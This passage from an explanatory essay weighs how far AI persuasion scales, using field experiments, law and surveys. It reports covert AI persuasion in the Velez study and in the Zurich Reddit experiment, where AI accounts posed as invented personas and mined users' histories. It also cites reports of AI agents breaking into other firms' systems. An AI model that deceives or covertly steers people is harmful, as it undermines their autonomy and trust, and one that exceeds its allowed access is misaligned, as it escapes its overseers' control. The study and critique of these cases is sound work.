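Version B of the treaty campaign wins 2.5 million converts because all 50 million listeners sit through a conversation, as the paid participants in laboratory experiments did. Outside the laboratory, most people ignore a persuader. Researchers account for this in field experiments by sending a message to a random part of a real population and later comparing everyone in that part, including those who never looked at the message, with the rest.

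### Two experiments on Facebook

The most famous field experiment predates conversational AI. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote. The message included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. About 600,000 users saw the same message without the faces, and another 600,000 saw no message.

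Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, checked the public voting records of 6.3 million users. People who saw a message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect. They estimated that the faces produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 among close friends of the people who saw them. The second estimate is less certain, because each close friend who saw the message raised a person's likelihood of voting by an estimated 0.224 percentage points, and chance alone could have produced an apparent effect of up to about 0.174.

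*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found that a similar message raised turnout again in the 2012 presidential election. Neither message told anyone whom to vote for.

Katherine Haenschen, a political scientist at Northeastern University, tested political advertisements during the 2018 midterms in Texas. Her sample was about 870,000 registered voters under 40 who had rarely or never voted before. For seven weeks, a progressive organisation showed Facebook advertisements to four random groups of 40,000. Each group saw advertisements on one issue: abortion rights, healthcare, immigration or gun control. Overall, the advertisements had almost no effect on turnout (−0.04 points). News@Northeastern (2022) reported in an interview with her that only the abortion rights advertisements seemed to raise turnout, and only in competitive congressional districts.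 The increase among women in those districts was 1.86 points.

That result does not prove that targeting works. Only about one voter in six lived in a competitive district, so the 1.86 points represent roughly 70 extra voters. Haenschen had not planned to compare women and men, and the result for women was barely statistically significant. The estimate for men was not much lower, at 1.42 points, though chance could explain it. The abortion advertisements may have worked on both sexes in close races, and the experiment is weak evidence that they worked only on women.

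### From a small effect to a number of people

Text messages raised turnout in the same midterms by 0.25 points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. If the treaty campaign texted 50 million people and had the same effect, it would bring out 125,000 extra voters. This estimate already includes people who ignored the text, because the 0.25 points is an average over everyone the researchers assigned to receive one.

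Multiplying by a large population also multiplies the uncertainty. The Facebook result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. Across 60 million people, that is between 34,000 and 430,000 votes. (Bond and colleagues' own figure of 60,000 is near the bottom of this range because they left out users whom they couldn't match to voting records.)

Getting people to vote is also easier to measure than changing their minds. A campaign that wants to persuade by conversation first has to get people to talk, and there is now some evidence of how often that happens.

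Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 people replied, fewer than 1% of those texted, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but without a comparison group of similar voters who received no text, her win is not evidence that the chatbot helped.

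Convos, the company that built the chatbot, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that it had worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. A competitor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about one for every hundred texts. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but he used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel listened to.

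These figures allow a more realistic estimate for a treaty campaign that texts 50 million people and offers each of them a conversation.

| Step | Rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | | 50,000,000 |
| Reply | 0.9%, as in Wisconsin | about 450,000 |
| Support the treaty because of the conversation | 21 in 100, as in one open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment | about 95,000 |
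| Still support it because of the conversation five weeks later | 57% of the initial effect | about 54,000 |

The last rate comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's experiment, talking to a chatbot about immigration moved opinions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points of that remained after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinion changes faded much faster over five to ten months, so a campaign that finished a year before the referendum might keep very little of its gain.

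The table probably overstates the campaign's effect. Some replies are requests to stop, and the figure of 21 in 100 comes from people whom researchers had paid to talk. Even so, 95,000 converts is less than 4% of version B's 2.5 million, although the chatbot in the table is about four times as persuasive per conversation. Most of the difference comes from people who never reply. Doubling the reply rate would gain a campaign as many converts as doubling its chatbot's persuasiveness, and might be easier.

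The 95,000 converts represent an average effect of 0.19 percentage points across everyone who received a text, which is in line with ordinary campaigning. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on recent chatbot studies, puts a realistic estimate for the effect of political advertising at less than one point. Some elections are decided by smaller margins, as in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

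Rival campaigns reduce the total further because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, they often target the same audiences. If the treaty's opponents ran an equally good chatbot, the net effect on the vote could be close to zero even though each side had changed thousands of minds. Jones and colleagues point out that messages urging people to vote usually do less in high-stakes elections, when voters are already hearing from many sources.

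Using more channels does not guarantee a result either. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment on about 148,000 voters around Houston whom a statistical model identified as likely to distrust elections. Roughly half of them received online videos, texts, television spots, display advertisements and postcards about the officials who enforce Texas election law. The campaign did not increase their trust in elections.

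Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At the chatbot prices, persuading 2.5 million voters would cost $120 million to $185 million. They also found that traditional campaigning was much easier to scale up, so the chatbot price per voter would probably rise long before a campaign had persuaded that many. These estimates date from 2025 and used older models, but better models don't make strangers more likely to answer a campaign's text.

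### Having users and persuading them

A company that runs a popular AI assistant can reach a large audience without texting strangers. OpenAI said in its September *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, 24 times the audience of version B. But most people open an assistant for help with something other than elections or voting. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.51 per cent of US conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned those topics, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation.

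Velez and colleagues tested how much a company could do with this kind of access. They built an assistant that 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks over eight weeks. After the first four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some of the assistants to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. These assistants were to raise the subject only when it fit the conversation, for instance when a participant was discussing jobs. Another group used an ordinary assistant for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

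The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. When the researchers treated one of the survey questions as a yes-or-no ballot, the covert campaign persuaded about 1 person in 100, a result chance could explain, and the open conversation persuaded 21 in 100.

Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never heard about it, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. But repetition didn't help much. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the case more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark seems to persuade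 people much less than a conversation about the subject. The assistant spent a median of 54 words on basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The covert campaign also led participants to rate the assistant as slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose assistant argued harder would presumably lose more users.

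Access could still do harm. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and didn't train the model to be persuasive, which a determined company could do. People who ask for advice may also be easier to influence than people who only want help with a budget. If one in 10,000 of OpenAI's weekly users asked how to vote, that would be 120,000 people a week. A company's user count indicates how much persuasion it could attempt, but is little evidence of how many minds it has changed.

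### Why points on a scale are not votes

Laboratory studies usually report an average shift on an attitude scale, but a shift of 10 points does not necessarily change 10 per cent of the vote. Suppose 100 people rate a treaty from 0 to 100 and vote for it if their rating is above 50. If all of them move from 20 to 30, the average rises by 10 points and nobody votes differently. If 20 of them move from 25 to 75 and the others stay put, the average also rises by 10 points, but the treaty gains 20 votes.

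Even someone who crosses the midpoint may not vote. In their study of petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how far each one moved opinions and how many signatures it produced. A second study with eight strategies found a correlation of 0.18, also too weak to distinguish from zero. With so few methods to compare, the studies could have missed a moderate relationship, but a campaigner can't assume that the method that changes attitudes most will also get people to act.

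In elections for office, persuading voters on one issue may not change their votes, because they choose between candidates who hold many positions. A voter persuaded to support a treaty may care more about taxes and still vote for a candidate who opposes the treaty.

Turnout records show that the 2010 Facebook message got people to vote, but because ballots are secret, the records can't show how those people voted or whether anyone changed their mind.

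### The secret accounts on r/changemyview

The case that has caused the most anger involved far fewer people. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts without telling the forum. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

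The comments included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers also used a second AI to search people's posting histories for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

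The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI posted more than 1,700 comments and that they were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This ratio doesn't measure how much better the AI was at arguing, because the AI also had personal information about the people it addressed and could make up experiences, advantages that an honest human commenter didn't have.

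Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", as Ho (2025) reported. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

These complaints have little to do with scale. The accounts posted about 14 comments a day, which a few enthusiastic members could have written. Skill isn't the main issue either, since the complaints would still apply if the comments had persuaded nobody.

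Most of the objections concern concealment. The researchers hid that an AI was writing the comments. *Zurich Uni's secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors' opinions* quotes the moderators, who called their forum "a decidedly human space that rejects undisclosed AI as a core value". The researchers also hid the experiment itself, so nobody could refuse to take part, and they lied about who was speaking. A human who pretended to be a rape survivor to win an argument would commit the same wrong as this last one. Labelling the comments as AI-written would have prevented it only because nobody would then have believed the stories.

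Concealing that a persuader is an AI may be wrong even if it has no effect on persuasion. As in the labelling experiments, Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI. People on the forum could still reasonably complain that they had given their time and sympathy to someone who didn't exist.

The search through posting histories is the only practice where the AI's abilities matter. A human could read a stranger's old posts before replying to him, but few would bother for every reply. The AI made this kind of insight easy to get, and the listener did not know that the other party had been studying him. Disclosure would have let him object, but it would not have reduced the information the AI had about him.

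The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. According to Willison, the moderators replied that nobody needs to experiment on people who haven't consented. A later experiment by Velez and colleagues supports the moderators, because its participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive information, and the researchers could still test covert persuasion for eight weeks. Knowing this may have put some participants on guard, so consent can make the results less realistic.

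### What a total effect leaves open

A randomised field experiment can show that a campaign changed how many people voted or what they believed on average, but usually not which people it changed. Nobody could name the 60,000 Facebook users who voted because of the message, and most of them probably couldn't tell that it was the reason they voted. So Benn and Lazar's "stochastic manipulation" is hard to prove in any individual case, even when the total effect is certain.

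The total also doesn't show how seeing friends' faces moved Facebook users, since different mechanisms would produce the same 0.39 points. The faces may have made users afraid of looking lazy, reminded them to vote, or given them evidence that people whose judgement they trusted thought the election mattered. The first explanation fits the account of manipulation as pressure, and the other two are close to ordinary reason-giving.

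The size of a campaign's effect does not show whether the campaign was manipulative. The abortion-rights advertisements may have raised turnout in close districts by giving voters a good reason to vote, in which case a larger increase would only mean that more people had heard that reason. A campaign with no measured effect could still have been manipulative, because a persuader can try to manipulate people and fail, or two dishonest campaigns can cancel each other out.

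To decide whether a campaign manipulated anyone, investigators need to know what it told people, what it hid from them and, on most accounts, how they responded. Sometimes the messages are enough to establish at least an attempt. For example, anyone who reads the invented survivor's comments and knows who wrote them can see the deception, without knowing whether any reader changed their mind.

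## How the law and the public judge unequal skill and mass reach

Judges and legislators often have to decide when one party's influence over another has gone too far. Their rules are useful evidence of what people conclude when they think carefully about similar cases, because a judge hears both sides of a real dispute and has to publish reasons that other judges will scrutinize. The rules don't prove what is moral, since laws can be unjust and lawmakers also want rules that are easy to apply.

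### Undue influence in English law

English courts can undo a gift or contract that one person obtained through undue influence over another. The leading modern case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which dealt with wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, explained that influence is undue when the resulting consent cannot fairly be treated as an expression of the person's free will. A person can exert undue influence through threats, but also without a threat, a lie or even an argument, by taking unfair advantage of someone who has come to trust or depend on them.

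The classic example is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). PastPaperHero's *Allcard v Skinner (1887) 36 Ch D 145* recounts that Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood and bound herself to absolute obedience. She gave substantial property to Skinner, the head of the order, without access to independent legal advice, and later asked for it back. The Court of Appeal accepted that she had been under Skinner's influence, but most of the judges refused to return the property because she had waited about six years after leaving the order. Lawyers call such a delay laches, which is one of the headings in the official report, ICLR's *Allcard v. Skinner*.

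Someone who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. Two facts together usually shift the burden to the other side:

1. The claimant trusted the other person with her affairs, or that person had gained ascendancy over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, for instance because a gift is too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives to account for.

Trust alone is not enough for a court to presume undue influence. Lord Nicholls thought the law would deserve ridicule if it presumed undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the courts assume that one party has influence over the other, and the claimant need only show that the transaction calls for an explanation.

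The person who benefited need not have behaved badly. In a later case, Sir Martin Nourse complained of "continuing misconceptions" about this and quoted a judge in *Allcard* to correct them. In Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, a woman defending a gift stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing, but she still lost. The court explained that it intervenes as a matter of public policy, to prevent a relationship of trust from disadvantaging the person who trusted.

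These cases give some support to people who think a persuader's position matters as well as the persuader's words, but less to people who object to superior skill as such. In 1975, Lord Denning proposed that English courts should grant relief for "inequality of bargaining power" in general, without asking whether one party had dominated the other's will. The other judges in that case relied on the orthodox doctrine, and ten years later the House of Lords declined to adopt his principle, so a shrewd buyer may still outbargain a naive seller.

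The AI in version C of the treaty campaign has a great advantage over its listener, but he has no special reason to trust it, because it discloses its goal at the start. Supporting a treaty also doesn't call for an explanation. If he had instead relied on the same AI to manage his money for years and, on its advice, given most of his savings to the company that runs it, both of the facts that shift the burden would be present. The company might then have to justify the gift even if it had told no lies.

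Evidence that the giver had independent advice can help rebut the presumption, but House of Lords judges do not treat it as a complete defence, because a person may understand exactly what she is signing and still be acting under someone else's influence. Lord Nicholls asked whether the advice had "an emancipating effect". For future loans, he said a bank would do enough if it met the wife privately, told her how much she could lose, warned her of the risk and urged her to see a solicitor. Banks preferred to leave all of this to solicitors, and he accepted that they could ordinarily rely on a solicitor's confirmation that he had advised the wife properly. The wives' lawyers called that system a charade because the advice was often perfunctory.

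In version C, an independent adviser would have to speak to the listener without the AI present, before the listener commits himself, and explain what the treaty requires and what the campaign left out. It would also help to tell him that the AI could have made nearly as good a case against the treaty. A well-briefed person could do all this without being able to out-argue the AI, just as a solicitor need not be a better talker than the husband. A rival campaign's AI would supply the missing objections too, but it would be trying to win the listener over, whereas an adviser owes him loyalty.

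This kind of advice is better at correcting ignorance than at correcting dependence. A listener who has come to defer to the AI on everything might understand the adviser's explanation perfectly and still do what the AI suggested. A month without the AI might help him more than advice from another expert.

*Etridge* is also relevant to reach. Loans of this kind were common, and nobody could investigate what each couple had said in private, so the judges required banks to take protective steps whenever a wife guaranteed her husband's debts. They did so even though Lord Nicholls presumed that only a small minority of wives were being wronged. The number of cases affected the precautions, but not whether a particular husband had misused his influence. A regulator could likewise require the campaign in version D to send all 50 million listeners a neutral summary, without accusing it of manipulating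 any of them.

### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some AI persuasion outright. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
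2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort the behaviour of a person or group, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* emphasises that a system can manipulate people without anyone intending it to. The system might have learned a manipulative technique in training because the technique worked.

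Skill matters mainly to the third condition. Regulators normally ask whether a technique would impair the decision of an average member of the targeted group, though they may consider its effect on a particular person if the system personalised its messages. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but cannot control or resist, which is one fear about a superhuman persuader. But being very persuasive is not itself a prohibited technique. The European Commission exempts lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason if people know about the attempt, receive accurate information and can weigh it for themselves.

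All four versions of the treaty campaign come close to that description. The campaign's silence about the best arguments against the treaty is the doubtful part, because under the guidelines an informed decision requires knowing the risks and benefits of each option. The guidelines also draw on consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead people if a trader presents it in a distorting way. An AI that used true statements to hide the weakness of the inspection scheme might therefore be using a deceptive technique.

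Article 5(1)(b) comes closer to a rule about unequal ability. It bans AI systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Regulators need not show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because these people are already less able to protect themselves. A superhuman AI might outmatch an ordinary adult as much as a clever adult outmatches a child, but the ban covers only the listed kinds of vulnerability. The European Commission also excludes weaknesses that anybody may have, such as loneliness. An adult who is merely less capable than the AI would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

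Regulators consider reach when deciding whether harm is significant. The guidelines list the number of people affected as one factor, alongside others such as the severity and duration of the harm. They also require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in every case. Suppose again that the campaign overstates the danger and thereby wins over 50,000 of its 50 million listeners. Each may have voted differently as a result, but that is hardly a material injury to his health or finances. On a strict reading, then, adding up small effects does not trigger the ban, and most of what Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation falls outside it.

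Other passages in the guidelines support a broader reading. The European Commission wants regulators to consider systemic and indirect harms, and notes that the Act is meant to protect democracy. Article 5(1)(b) does not explicitly mention harm to groups, but the Commission counts it there too, giving the example of a chatbot that polarises society by targeting vulnerable communities with misinformation. Whether misleading a whole electorate is a significant harm remains an open question, which the guidelines can't settle because they do not bind the courts.

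A system can also manipulate people without breaking this law. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Most of the philosophers' definitions of manipulation do not require harm, so the Act cannot show which of them is right.

Regulators have had little time to test any of this. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibitions yet, partly because they lacked experience with them. The Commission also gained powers on 2 August 2026 to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models,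 inspect the models and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National authorities started slowly, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found contact points listed for only eight of the 27 member states in March.

Since the guidelines appeared, an amending regulation has added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) connects the changes with protecting children and describes a ban on certain systems that generate or manipulate realistic images and video. This has little to do with persuading adults by argument.

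Early enforcement has not clarified much about persuasion either. *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) announced in September 2026 that the Danish regulator had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. Telemarketers persuade strangers for a living, but they could also break other parts of Article 5, such as the ban on reading employees' emotions at work. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes a case from the following month as the first enforcement test, but that case concerns hacking. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents broke into other firms' systems.

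### Surveillance and campaign spending in the United States

American judges have dealt with quantity more directly, in two lines of cases that seem to point in opposite directions.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a satellite tracker to a suspected drug dealer's car and tracked it for 28 days without a valid warrant. All nine Supreme Court justices found that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device, while Justice Alito, joined by three others, relied on the length of the tracking. He accepted that briefly following a car on public roads, where anyone may watch it, is not a search, but he concluded that four weeks of tracking was. He pointed out that the greatest protection of privacy used to be practical, because tailing someone for a month took a large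 team and several vehicles, so police rarely did it.

Justice Sotomayor added that cheap, secret tracking escapes the ordinary checks on police, such as limited budgets and public hostility. The Court based its holding in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) on similar reasoning. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone companies, averaging about 100 locations a day. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining as little as seven days of such records is a search. Chief Justice Roberts noted that because the companies keep these records for everyone, police can look back through the movements of people who were not suspects at the time.

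Search law is the best legal parallel to premise 3 of the argument about the four versions, which holds that the campaign's technique is acceptable only while reach and skill are limited. It also parallels premise 5, because watching someone on the street becomes a search only when there is enough of it, so a difference of degree changes what kind of act it is in law. But judges define a search partly by what privacy people reasonably expect, which depends on how much watching is practical, and most definitions of manipulation have no similar element. Cohen's is an exception, since his criteria include how far the situation led the target to expect influence.

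The parallel is weaker in other respects. *Jones* and *Carpenter* are about collecting a lot of information on one person. The equivalent in persuasion would be a campaign that contacted the same listener every day for months, whereas version B talks to each listener once. A month of someone's movements also reveals things that no single trip does, such as an illness or an affair, but 50 million separate conversations don't reveal anything new to each listener. The driver also had no chance to refuse, while anyone can leave the treaty conversation. Finally, Justice Scalia asked in *Jones* why four weeks was too long and where the line should fall, and critics of mass persuasion face the same question about audience size.

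The campaign-finance cases concern the kind of reach that matters for version B. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on donations to candidates, because large donations can corrupt politicians or appear to. But it struck down limits on what people could spend on their own political messages. Congress had partly wanted to even out the influence of rich and poor, and the Court said that restricting some people's speech to strengthen others' relative voice was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

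*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) extended this to independent spending by corporations. It overruled a 1990 decision that had let a state restrict such spending because corporate wealth could distort elections. But the Court voted eight to one to uphold rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves.

*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) is less famous but fits the treaty campaign even better. The Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending money to influence most referendums. The state feared that companies would drown out other voices. The Court answered that advocacy might well persuade voters, but that this was no reason to suppress it. It said that evidence of an imminent threat to democratic processes would deserve consideration, but that the state had shown none. The field experiments on mass campaigns have so far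 provided little such evidence.

This reasoning applies quite well to version B, since the software makes an honest case that voters are free to reject. It applies less well to version D, because the justices trusted voters to judge competing arguments and never considered a persuader whose case would sound almost as good if it were false. A right against government restriction also does not show that the speaker is behaving fairly. Someone can think a billionaire should not buy every advertising slot before a referendum and also think officials should not have the power to stop him.

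The two lines of cases conflict less than they appear to, because both protect citizens from the state. The surveillance cases limit what the government may find out about people, and the spending cases limit its power to restrict their speech. Neither line directly addresses a private organisation that talks to a whole country. If a government ran version D to win support for its own policies, Sotomayor's worry about power without ordinary checks would apply much more strongly.

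Courts elsewhere have given more weight to equality. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Canadian Supreme Court upheld limits on election advertising by groups other than parties and candidates, which were meant to keep the wealthy from dominating the debate. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which applied even to truthful advertisements. The British government wanted to keep rich groups from distorting public debate, and the judges also mentioned the immediate and powerful effect of broadcasting.

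These judges treated reach as a reason to restrict honest persuasion because it made opportunities for influence unequal. Their reasoning supports the separate-wrong claim. They did not need to find that an advertisement had manipulated any viewer. Careful people disagree about whether governments should equalise reach, and the judges' vote was close, at nine to eight.

### What the public objects to

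Surveys show strong objections to political tailoring. For *Americans Roundly Reject Tailored Political Advertising* (2012), Joseph Turow and colleagues interviewed about 1,500 American internet users by telephone. Eighty-six per cent did not want political advertising "tailored to your interests", compared with 61 per cent for advertisements for products and services. *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online* (2021), by Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues, surveyed about a thousand people in each of Germany, Great Britain and the United States. Most people in all three countries opposed personalised political campaigning but accepted personalised shopping and entertainment.

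The method of tailoring may be the same in politics and shopping, so the difference in people's answers suggests that they care about what is at stake for everyone else. That fits an objection about power over elections at least as well as one about manipulation. But the questions asked what people wanted or accepted, so the answers don't show which objection they had in mind. Tailoring also requires personal data, and many of those who said no may have been thinking about privacy.

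People also judge a technique partly by whether they like its purpose. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioral policy interventions*, David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers (2017) asked American adults to judge nudges, such as enrolling people in a programme automatically unless they opt out. People thought better of the same nudge when it was illustrated with a policy their own political side favoured, and practising policymakers showed the same bias. A survey asking whether the treaty campaign was manipulative might therefore mostly measure support for the treaty.

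People can also judge AI persuaders differently when they learn more about them, as they did in the British trial where a card revealed the chatbot's hidden instructions. That is a reasonable response to concealment, but it provides little evidence of how people judge skill or reach, since the card had no information about either.

Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell tested how the number of victims affects judgments in a related area, fraud, in *The Scope-Severity Paradox* (2011). People judged the same fraud more severely when they read that it had harmed three people than when they read that it had harmed thirty. The researchers think a small group is easier to picture and so arouses more sympathy. They also found that real juries had imposed lower punitive damages on defendants who had harmed more people.

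Hardly anyone would defend the view that defrauding thirty people is less serious than defrauding three, so the result is a reason to be careful when interpreting public opinion on scale. If people judged version B no more harshly than version A, they might believe that reach is irrelevant, or they might be unable to feel the difference between 300 listeners and 50 million.

The four versions of the treaty campaign would make a better survey. Every participant would read the same transcript, and the researchers would vary only what they said about the persuader's ability and the size of its audience. They would ask separately whether the persuader manipulated the listener, whether it wronged him in some other way, and whether the campaign had too much power. Half the participants should favour the treaty and half oppose it. It would also help to show some participants a single version and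 others all four side by side, because people notice numbers much more easily when they can compare them.
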